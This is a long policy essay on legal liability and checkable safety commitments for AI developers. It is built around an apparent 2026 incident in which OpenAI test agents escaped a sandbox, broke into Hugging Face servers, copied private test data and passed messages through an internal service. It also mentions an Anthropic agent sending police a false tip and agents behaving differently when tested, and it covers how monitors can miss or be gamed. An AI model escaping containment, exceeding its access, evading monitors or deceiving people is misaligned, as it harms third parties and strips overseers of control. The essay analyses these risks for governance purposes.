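Hugging Face would find it harder to recover its losses than to argue that OpenAI was careless. Its losses are likely to be the costs of investigating the attack, replacing credentials and rebuilding systems, and American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone on their premises.

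Hugging Face has a better claim than those businesses because the agents entered its systems directly. It could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers. OpenAI would reply that the servers still work and that the real loss is staff time. Judges could reasonably disagree about this, and whether the claim is worth bringing might depend on the answer.

Hugging Face's customers are in a weaker position. OpenAI has stressed that the incident did not affect its own customers' data, but Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua. Many of those affected may have suffered no measurable loss, though the owner of a private AI test could be an exception. Agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and a test loses much of its value once models can learn the answers. Yet this too is a financial loss, so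 the owner might recover nothing even if a jury found OpenAI careless.

Ramakrishnan proposes changing this rule so that a developer's duty of care extends to economic and emotional harm if its model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's servers is an example, since a person who did it deliberately could go to prison. The change would let Hugging Face claim its costs without arguing over whether they count as property damage. It would also expose developers to claims from very large numbers of people after one incident, which is the main reason courts restrict recovery for these losses.

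### California's investigation

Public authorities don't face the same difficulty over losses. On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI and described the model as operating "without reasonable controls or oversight", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

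California opened a formal investigation in September, served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The case was still at an early stage in December. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily edited documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents.

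Bonta's suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, but not negligence. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta does not have to prove what Hugging Face lost. But California law requires the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, so the court may still have to weigh the danger of OpenAI's tests against their usefulness.

OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company is a private wrong, not a public one. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet could be the next target. The later incidents make his argument more persuasive, though a court might hesitate to treat that risk as an injury to the public.

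The penalties may matter less than the other orders a court could make. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, at $2,500 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. If the court ordered changes, it would have to decide what adequate containment involves, and after LabMD it would be wise to name specific measures.

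### Is negligence the right test?

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it accounts for benefits that developers can't charge for. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion of harm that no precaution could prevent, while its developer would earn only $1 billion. If the developer had to pay for all of that harm, it would not build the model, and the public would be worse off. Under negligence, the developer would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have avoided.

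Proving what reasonable care required is difficult. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, Hugging Face could take its case to a jury by showing what the agents did. The doctrine would also apply if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect. The jury could still find that OpenAI had been careful, but OpenAI would have a strong reason to produce its records, whereas under the ordinary rule a company can benefit from a lack of evidence.

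In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil doubts that a developer that took the standard precautions would face any liability. If nobody knows how to make a powerful agent reliably safe, an injured person may be unable to name anything the developer should have done differently. Weil therefore favours strict liability for some of these harms.

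A plaintiff could name several precautions that were missing in the July incident, so it is not a good example of Weil's problem, but the next incident might be. OpenAI now has stronger sandboxes, wider monitoring and a 30-minute rule. If an agent got past all of them, the victim would have a much weaker negligence claim, even if the damage were worse. The victim could argue that running the test at all was unreasonable, but a jury might be reluctant to condemn a test meant to make models safer.

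Voluntary standards could help identify missing precautions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already have legal force through tort law, because American courts ask what was reasonable and not merely what was common. One of the paper's four authors works at Hugging Face, though the paper predates the incident.

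"Legal force" is somewhat too strong. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts usually treat a voluntary standard as one piece of evidence, and a general framework may not be specific enough to settle a dispute about a particular sandbox. But the basic point is sound. If a published standard had recommended monitoring every hacking test, a lab that didn't monitor one would have had to explain why, whether or not its own framework mentioned monitoring.

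Kierans and colleagues also expect careful developers to benefit from documenting their safety work. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Ramakrishnan, however, thinks the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because a company that looks for a danger creates evidence that it knew about it.

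Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different kinds of record. A log showing that staff stopped a suspicious run within ten minutes helps the lab in court, so the lab has good reason to keep it. A study showing that its agents often try to escape mainly helps the other side. OpenAI's account of the incident contains both kinds, and its opponents will use the table of warnings in it. Another lab watching the case might decide to publish less. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that regulators or independent experts need the power to check how developers investigate their models' risks before anyone gets hurt.

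## How can an effort clause be written so that outsiders can check it?

An effort clause is checkable if two competent outsiders with the same records would agree on whether the company complied. To write one, a company has to replace words such as "appropriate" with events that either happened or didn't, like a test on a certain date. Some judgments can't be replaced this way, especially whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For those, the company can at least explain its reasoning so that others can find the weak points.

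The order in the LabMD case failed this test, because equally qualified experts could disagree about whether a security programme was "reasonably designed".

A clause can be checkable but lenient, like xAI's limit on dishonesty. A promise to take "every conceivable precaution" is very strict, but nobody could check it.

A company can test a draft clause before adopting it. It could give two reviewers the same files on 20 past incidents, ask each whether the company complied, and rewrite any wording that led them to different answers.

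### What a checkable clause contains

A checkable clause needs six parts. Without any one of them, reviewers have something to argue about.

| Part | What reviewers argue about without it |
|---|---|
| A measurable trigger | Whether the duty had started to apply |
| A required response | What the company had to do |
| A deadline | Whether it acted soon enough |
| A named decision-maker | Whose approval counted |
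| A record | What actually happened |
| A rule for justified departures | Whether an exception was legitimate |

Existing frameworks often don't specify what triggers a duty to act. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's abilities and safeguards. The paper recommends replacing such optional steps with if-then commitments. For instance, Anthropic could have promised that if a model scored within ten points of a threshold, two outside experts would review the results before release.

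Even a promise to keep up with change can include commitments that outsiders can check. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures to "evolve substantially". The paper suggests that a company expecting such changes could name the sources it will follow, explain how it will choose which new measures to adopt, and make someone responsible for introducing them.

A company's records matter as much as the wording of the clause. Reviewers can use system logs and message threads to trace what the company did on a particular day, whereas a policy document only shows what it meant to do.

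A duty of effort written this way still doesn't guarantee safety. A promise to pause a suspicious run within 30 minutes is a duty of result, but it covers only a step the company controls, and the company still doesn't promise that no agent will ever escape.

### Pairing a level of risk with a level of control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing the trigger and the response as a pair of thresholds. The first is usually a level of model capability, and the second is how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues later used this approach as their benchmark.

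The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must maintain level 3 on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. The rule is meant to keep the yearly chance of causing more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Any two of the ability threshold, the safeguard threshold and the risk tolerance determine the third. A company that wants a more capable model at the same level of risk therefore needs better safeguards. If it can't improve them, it has to stop at a lower level of ability or admit that it is accepting more risk. Campos and colleagues think developers will often face that choice, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

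An outsider with the test results can check the 60%, and a security auditor can check the level of protection. Checking that the two together keep the risk below 1% is much harder. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking each route to disaster into steps and asking experts to estimate each one. For example, experts could say which hacking task a model must be able to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rises by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that such links remain hard to establish.

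American aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers can support such estimates with long records of how parts fail, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

A pair of thresholds is useful even if the link between them is rough. A company that publishes both numbers before testing a model can't easily decide afterwards that whatever safeguards it has are enough. But Stelling and colleagues scored none of the twelve companies above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted requests probably comes closest, but it applies to every model xAI releases, so it isn't paired with a level of ability.

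### A worked rewrite

Suppose a framework said, "We will maintain appropriate monitoring of internal agents." A company that monitored its coding agents but not its hacking tests, as OpenAI did in July 2026, could argue that it had complied.

The drafter can begin by defining the scope, replacing "internal agents" with "every run in which a model can execute code or use a network", including training and tests. A reviewer can then compare a list of those runs with the monitor's log, and any run missing from the log is a breach.

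The trigger is a severe alert, which the company defines as a report that an agent has tried to reach an unapproved network address, use credentials nobody gave it, or interfere with the monitor. After a severe alert, the on-call engineer must pause the run within 30 minutes unless the alert proves false. OpenAI adopted the same time limit after the Hugging Face break-in.

The clause should also require someone outside the research team, such as the head of security, to decide when a paused run can restart. That person must first sign a statement of what caused the alert. Under this requirement, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain the agents' behaviour in writing before the tests restarted in July.

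A company could meet all these terms with a monitor that never raised an alert, so the clause also has to require a test of how often the monitor misses something. It could require that staff outside the monitoring team secretly plant 60 test events each quarter, such as an agent trying a stolen password, and that the monitor catch all of them.

If the monitor missed 5% of such events, it would catch 60 in a row only about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the 60th power). Catching all 60 therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a true miss rate below about 5%. The usual shortcut for this limit is to divide 3 by the number of tests, and 3 ÷ 60 is 5%. To support a miss rate below 1%, the monitor would have to catch about 300 events in a row.

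A monitor that misses only 1% of events would catch all 60 just 55% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would put the company in breach of the clause in almost half of all quarters. A fairer test would use 300 events and allow up to 8 misses. It would apply the same 5% limit at the same confidence, and a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would pass more than 99% of the time.

Either result holds only for events like those in the test. Sixty versions of the same password theft provide little evidence about an agent that passes messages through an internal service, as OpenAI's agents did. The staff who plant the events also can't include a method that nobody has thought of.

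With records and a rule for exceptions added, the clause might read:

> An automated monitor will check every run in which a model can execute code or use a network. After a severe alert, the on-call engineer will pause the run within 30 minutes unless they record evidence that the alert is false. The run may restart only after the head of security signs a statement of the cause. Each quarter, staff outside the monitoring team will plant 300 varied test events without warning. If the monitor misses more than 8, we will stop all hacking tests until the monitor passes a new test with different events. We will keep all logs, alerts, test results and signed statements for three years. Before a run starts, the head of security may exempt it in writing for up to 14 days if another safeguard replaces the monitor. We will publish the number of exemptions each quarter.

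Suppose the monitor had raised a severe alert on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders advised that the run didn't have to stop. Reviewers would have to debate whether the company's monitoring was "appropriate" under the original clause, but under the new one they would compare the time of the alert with the run log. They would find a breach, because the alert was genuine and the run continued.

Reviewers could still disagree about what makes test events "varied" under the new clause, or whether a substitute safeguard is good enough. They could also agree that the company had complied but think that 8 missed events in 300 is far too many.

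### What to fix now and what to leave open

Only some requirements are ready to be written this way. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific the law could be about nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023.

They concluded that reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security requirements could be moderately specific. Requirements for dangerous-capability tests and misuse prevention had to stay abstract, because best practice didn't yet exist and each company knew best how to draw out its own models' abilities.

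California legislators have since made a similar distinction in SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents but doesn't specify how good their safeguards must be. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

The monitoring clause specifies deadlines, records and a measured result but leaves open how the monitor works, so it is not too specific by this standard. Schuett and colleagues suggest a similar approach to misuse, in which standards bodies could set how well a model must resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) and let the company choose the technique.

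| A rule can fix now | A standard still has to cover |
|---|---|
| Which events to log and how long to keep the logs | Whether the monitor looks for the right events |
| How soon to report an incident | How dangerous an unfamiliar incident is |
| Who signs before a release or restart | Whether that person's reasons are good |
| How often to repeat a test | Whether the test drew out the model's full ability |
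| That the company states its risk tolerance in numbers | Whether that tolerance is acceptable |

The last row is partly a political question. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, because the public bears much of the risk. Until they do, the company has to set the tolerance itself and defend its choice.

### How a safety case makes judgment reviewable

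AI developers can also write safety cases, as offshore operators must. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that an AI developer can make in one: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

Suppose a company wants to test how well a new model hacks. It suspects that the model is good at hacking, so it can't argue that the model is unable to cause harm. Instead it makes a control argument, which is that its safeguards will contain the model. It estimates that an agent will escape from the sandbox in 2% of test rounds and that the monitor will miss 5% of escapes. The chance of an undetected escape is then 0.1% per round. Over 200 rounds a year, the chance of at least one undetected escape is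 about 18%.

A reviewer can now object to something more precise than "appropriate". One might accept all the estimates but consider an 18% chance far too high. Another might doubt that the two safeguards fail independently, since an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to avoid the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the agents that escaped, the yearly chance of an undetected escape would be about 87%. The reviewers might still disagree, but the company would know to test the monitor on agents that have already escaped a sandbox, which could settle whether the safeguards fail independently.

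The judgment itself stays open, but the work around it can follow rules. A framework can require a finished safety case before a test starts, with a named author and a list of the assumptions that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* shows how to check that a company keeps its case accurate after releasing a model. The paper divides this aim into five yes-or-no controls:

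- Two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- The company reviews its threat models every quarter.
- The team discusses the safety case after each release.

A reviewer would test a random selection of such controls. Where a yes-or-no answer is too crude, the paper suggests grading a process on a five-level scale. For example, a company that has promised to forecast when its models will reach a threshold would be at level 1 if it made few or no forecasts. It would reach level 3, a common target, if it made them consistently and used them in its decisions.

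Such checks show whether people are maintaining the argument, but not whether it is right. A company could answer yes to all five questions about a safety case as bad as the Nimrod's. Somebody with enough expertise still has to read the safety case and try to prove it wrong. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to find this easier than writing detailed rules, which is probably true, but they also say regulators urgently need to build that expertise.

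Small changes of wording can also undo the commitment. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that it "will" update its safety cases in response to new test results and revised threat models. In version 3.0, according to Stelling and colleagues, it says that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary.

### Gaming

People who know how they will be measured can improve their score without improving what it is meant to measure. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI company could similarly tune its monitor to catch the planted events and little else. The agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

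Changing the events every quarter, keeping them secret and publishing every attempt would help. A monitor that misses 5% of events has about a 60% chance of at least one perfect score in 20 attempts at the 60-event test, so a company that reported only its best result could make a poor monitor look good.

Staff can also game the trigger. If an alert stops an expensive run, they have a reason to call it false. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's old promise to pause. Under the rewritten clause, engineers have to record their evidence, and a reviewer can recheck a sample of the alerts they dismissed. This should catch careless dismissals, but not a team that quietly makes the monitor less sensitive between tests.

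### Ageing

Precise rules go out of date. A threshold of 60% on a set of hacking exercises stops being informative once every new model passes it. A rule that requires a monitor to read a model's written reasoning would lose its value if models stopped writing their reasoning down.

A limit on missed events would go out of date more slowly, because it would apply to any kind of monitor. A clause can also refer to a standard that others keep up to date, as the FTC did with "current cryptographic standards", but AI has few standards mature enough for that. Otherwise, the company can set a date for reviewing each number and keep the old number in force until it publishes a replacement and explains why it chose it.

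A company could use the review to remove the number. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of when its threshold for automated AI research would apply. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Publishing a list of changes would make weakened commitments like these easier to see, but wouldn't prevent them.

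Schuett and colleagues expect AI rules to become more specific as knowledge improves, but nuclear power regulators in the United States moved from detailed requirements towards broader principles, starting in the 1990s. The detailed requirements hadn't prevented the Three Mile Island accident, and many people found them too burdensome.

### Minimums that become maximums

A company that may miss up to 8 events in 300 has little reason to aim for 2, even if the improvement would be cheap. A precise minimum can therefore lead a careful company to do less than it would under a vague duty. Lord Cullen made a similar criticism of detailed offshore regulations.

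One remedy is to tighten the limit automatically. If the monitor misses no more than 2 events in each of four quarters, the limit could fall from 8 to 4. But this gives a company a reason not to do too well, because a good year leads to a stricter limit.

It is probably better to keep a general duty of care in addition to specific numerical minimums. The company would have to meet every minimum and also take any further precaution that was clearly worth its cost. Reviewers could settle most cases quickly from the records and would need to argue only about the few in which a company had met every minimum but ignored an obvious danger. The drawback is uncertainty, because a company could meet every minimum and still be found in breach.

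## Who should check, and what should passing count for?

Checking a developer's safety efforts takes more than one kind of checker. An auditor can compare the developer's records with its promises, but judging whether the safeguards are good enough takes people who understand the models. Only a government can force an unwilling company to give either of them access. A passed check should usually count as evidence that the developer took care. It should not yet block lawsuits, because the methods are immature and developers can often choose who checks them.

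What the checker was asked to find out also matters. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* defines a compliance review as an outside party's assessment of whether a company follows its framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the risks. A company that kept to a lenient limit, such as xAI's on dishonesty, would pass a compliance review but might fail an adequacy review.

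Compliance reviews could start now for any clause that sets a deadline or requires a log. By 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 had both committed to commissioning such reviews. The main drawbacks are the expense, the risk of leaking sensitive information, and the embarrassment of a bad result, though reviews are partly meant to expose companies to that embarrassment.

### Four kinds of checker

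| Checker | Access | Independence | Competence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Usually everything | Low, since the company controls their careers | Know the company's systems well | None without permission |
| Paid outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, since the company chooses and pays them | Good with records, weaker on dangerous capabilities | Usually a short opinion |
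| Evaluators with publication rights | Whatever the company agrees to show | Unpaid in METR's case, but reliant on continued access | Good with models, but few in number | Their own report, with redactions |
| Government examiners | Whatever the law lets them demand | High, though exposed to politics | Hard to recruit at public salaries | Depends on the law |

Internal auditors are the easiest to set up, and they can trace a problem across message threads without negotiating access. Their findings are more useful to the board than to the public.

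Paying an outsider does not fully solve this. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. An AI developer's auditor could also be tempted to go easy on the developer if it sold the developer consulting or bought its models at a discount.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

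METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most detailed example of giving an evaluator publication rights. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to verify the developer's commitments and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

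The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. METR's team has company laptops and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

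METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026)).

From August to October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears on the company's threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,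 so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it described in October. The work began two months before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Heavy redaction can therefore be avoided, although this may be harder when the subject is how a company improves its models.

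Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes other limits. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

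Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for authority, because a bank can't tell an examiner to drop a line of inquiry, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has one advantage, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

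The point about authority is hard to dispute, but the one about closeness is weaker, because METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including its October criticism of the company's risk report. Still, outsiders can't tell how much more critical a less dependent reviewer would have been.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, whoever does the checking. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims about risk precise enough to prove false. Cotra argues that standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, which is a reason to object to heavy redaction even if the reviewer is honest and capable.

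Cotra's objection applies mainly to adequacy reviews. A reviewer doesn't need new science to check whether a company paused a suspicious run within 30 minutes.

### Verification in California

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to routinely check whether developers follow their frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because officials would otherwise depend on whistleblowers, the press and incidents too large to hide.

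In the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices the state must make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Of these choices, the level of detail probably matters most for verification, because a reviewer can do little with a framework that contains nothing checkable.

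Recruiting reviewers may be difficult because developers often want to hire the people who understand frontier AI well enough to inspect a developer. Since working on the guide, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

In September, Newsom signed AB 1405 along with SB 813. AB 1405 creates a California registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the publication that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations to audit against. Someone still has to write those expectations, because a registry of auditors does not supply them.

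### How much a pass could count in court

A legislature could give a passed check any of four levels of legal weight.

| Weight | What an injured person would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prove carelessness as if there had been no check | A check that did not cover the risk in question |
| Evidence of care | Prove carelessness to a jury that may consider the check | SB 813 |
| Presumption of care | Produce evidence strong enough to overturn the check | Texas's rule for products that meet federal safety standards |
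| Full protection | Nothing, because the claim fails | Michigan's immunity for makers of approved drugs, which the state repealed in 2023 |

How much weight a pass deserves depends on how often the checker passes careless companies. Suppose 80 of every 100 reviews involve a careful company and 20 a careless one. A strict checker passes 95% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones, or 76 careful and 6 careless companies. A company that passes has only about a 7% chance of being careless, down from 20%. If a lenient checker also passes 95% of the careful companies but 90% of the careless ones, the chance is still 19%, so its approval is almost worthless as evidence. A court would be wrong to give both checkers' passes the same weight, and full protection for any pass would most benefit the lenient checker's clients.

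The scope and date of the check matter too. A compliance review provides little evidence of whether the framework required enough. Any review done in January is also of little use for judging a new kind of hacking test that the company starts in June, or a model that it has updated many times since.

Another drawback of a presumption in favour of an AI developer is that an injured person, with no access to the company, would have to show that a reviewer with inside access was wrong. British law does the opposite with employers, who must justify their precautions because they have the records. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by giving the injured person the reviewer's working papers. For now, treating a pass as evidence seems safest, because a jury can then weigh the review according to how thorough it was.

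### Ball's certification scheme

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger reward for developers. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that check whether a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models.

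Suppose a criminal used a certified developer's chatbot to write malware that shut down a hospital. The hospital could sue the criminal, but not the developer, even if it thought the developer's filters were poor. The protection would not have helped OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was misusing the model. It also would not stop a state from suing under consumer protection law over misleading safety claims.

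Ball, who wrote the paper before joining OpenAI, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas several private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of verifying compliance, and compete on cost. They would oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because individual models change too often to be a stable target. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

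Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, adds that courts are poorly placed to set the standard because judges and juries are not experts. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. By then, other developers might learn almost nothing from the verdict about what to do.

These are good reasons to want experts to set the standard in advance, but weaker reasons to let developers choose among competing experts, since a developer could pick whichever body was easiest to satisfy. Ball includes safeguards against this danger, but the small number of frontier developers makes it worse. If a certifier had five clients of equal size, refusing to certify one of them could cost it a fifth of its income. Its staff might also hope to be hired by those clients.

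Certifiers can fail even without such pressure. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

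An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better incentives can make audits more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to receive randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

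A government could assign AI certifiers in the same way, though this would remove much of the competition that Ball wants. Rechecking their work would be harder than remeasuring a chimney, because two competent teams might disagree in good faith about whether a developer met a heightened standard of care. The scheme would work better if the standard consisted mostly of checkable clauses.

### The case for strict liability

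Some campaigners think outsiders will never be able to verify care well enough, so liability should not depend on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill, published in July, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold all the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

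Suppose a precaution costs a developer $20 million and would avert $50 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer pays for that harm only if someone can prove that it should have taken the precaution and didn't. If victims could prove this 30% of the time, skipping the precaution would cost the developer an expected $15 million, less than taking it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm, so it would save money by taking the precaution, and no auditor or jury would have to decide what was reasonable.

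The bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. A harm would be catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. These totals could come from a single event or from any 12-month period. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. If it released a model's weights, it would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving modified versions. Businesses that only use or distribute the model would be exempt.

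The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall far below these thresholds. Victims of lesser harms would still have to rely on negligence and product liability, which the bill leaves in place. Victims of a catastrophe would still have to prove that the model caused it, which could be difficult if, say, a terrorist had used textbooks and other software as well as a chatbot. The bill therefore only partly solves the problem of hidden evidence.

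Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports growing support for strict liability after a series of incidents with uncontrolled AI agents. Gabriel Weil's argument about harms that no known precaution would prevent also supports it. In many places, tiger owners already face strict liability, even if they keep the animal in a good cage.

Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' markets. Open-source AI could suffer because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them or see what people do with them. A developer might move into its customers' markets because it would be paying for accidents in other companies' products, and could control those products better if it made them itself.

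The most serious doubt about whether it would work is that developers can't pay more than they have, so even strict liability gives them too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt them many times over. Compulsory insurance could help by making an insurer examine the risk and charge for it, but insurers have limits too, and the institute's summary of the bill doesn't mention requiring it.

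Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard mainly because developers can't charge for all the benefits their models bring. That argument is more convincing for ordinary harms than for catastrophes, where the public might reasonably prefer a developer to hold back. It therefore has less force against a narrow bill like the institute's, which doesn't cover ordinary harms.

### Liability and the search for new risks

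Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks applies to strict liability as well as negligence. A company's knowledge of a risk matters less under strict liability, but the company still benefits if nobody can trace an injury to its model, so it has a reason to keep poor logs. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules would adequately solve the problem.

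This is especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to complete American visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. As Kahn describes it, Anthropic seems to have found these incidents only by searching old logs months later. The White House responded by ordering frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of this kind, but a company that doesn't look for incidents will have fewer to disclose.

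Ramakrishnan proposes checks before any harm occurs. A regulator could put this into practice by requiring companies to keep complete logs, search them by a fixed date and let an outside reviewer repeat part of the search. Courts could also presume that missing records would have hurt the company's case, much as the new EU directive presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to produce.

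Lawmakers could also make honest investigation less risky. American law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect a reviewer's analysis of an incident while leaving the logs available to anyone who sued. Protecting the logs as well would go too far, because victims might then have no evidence.

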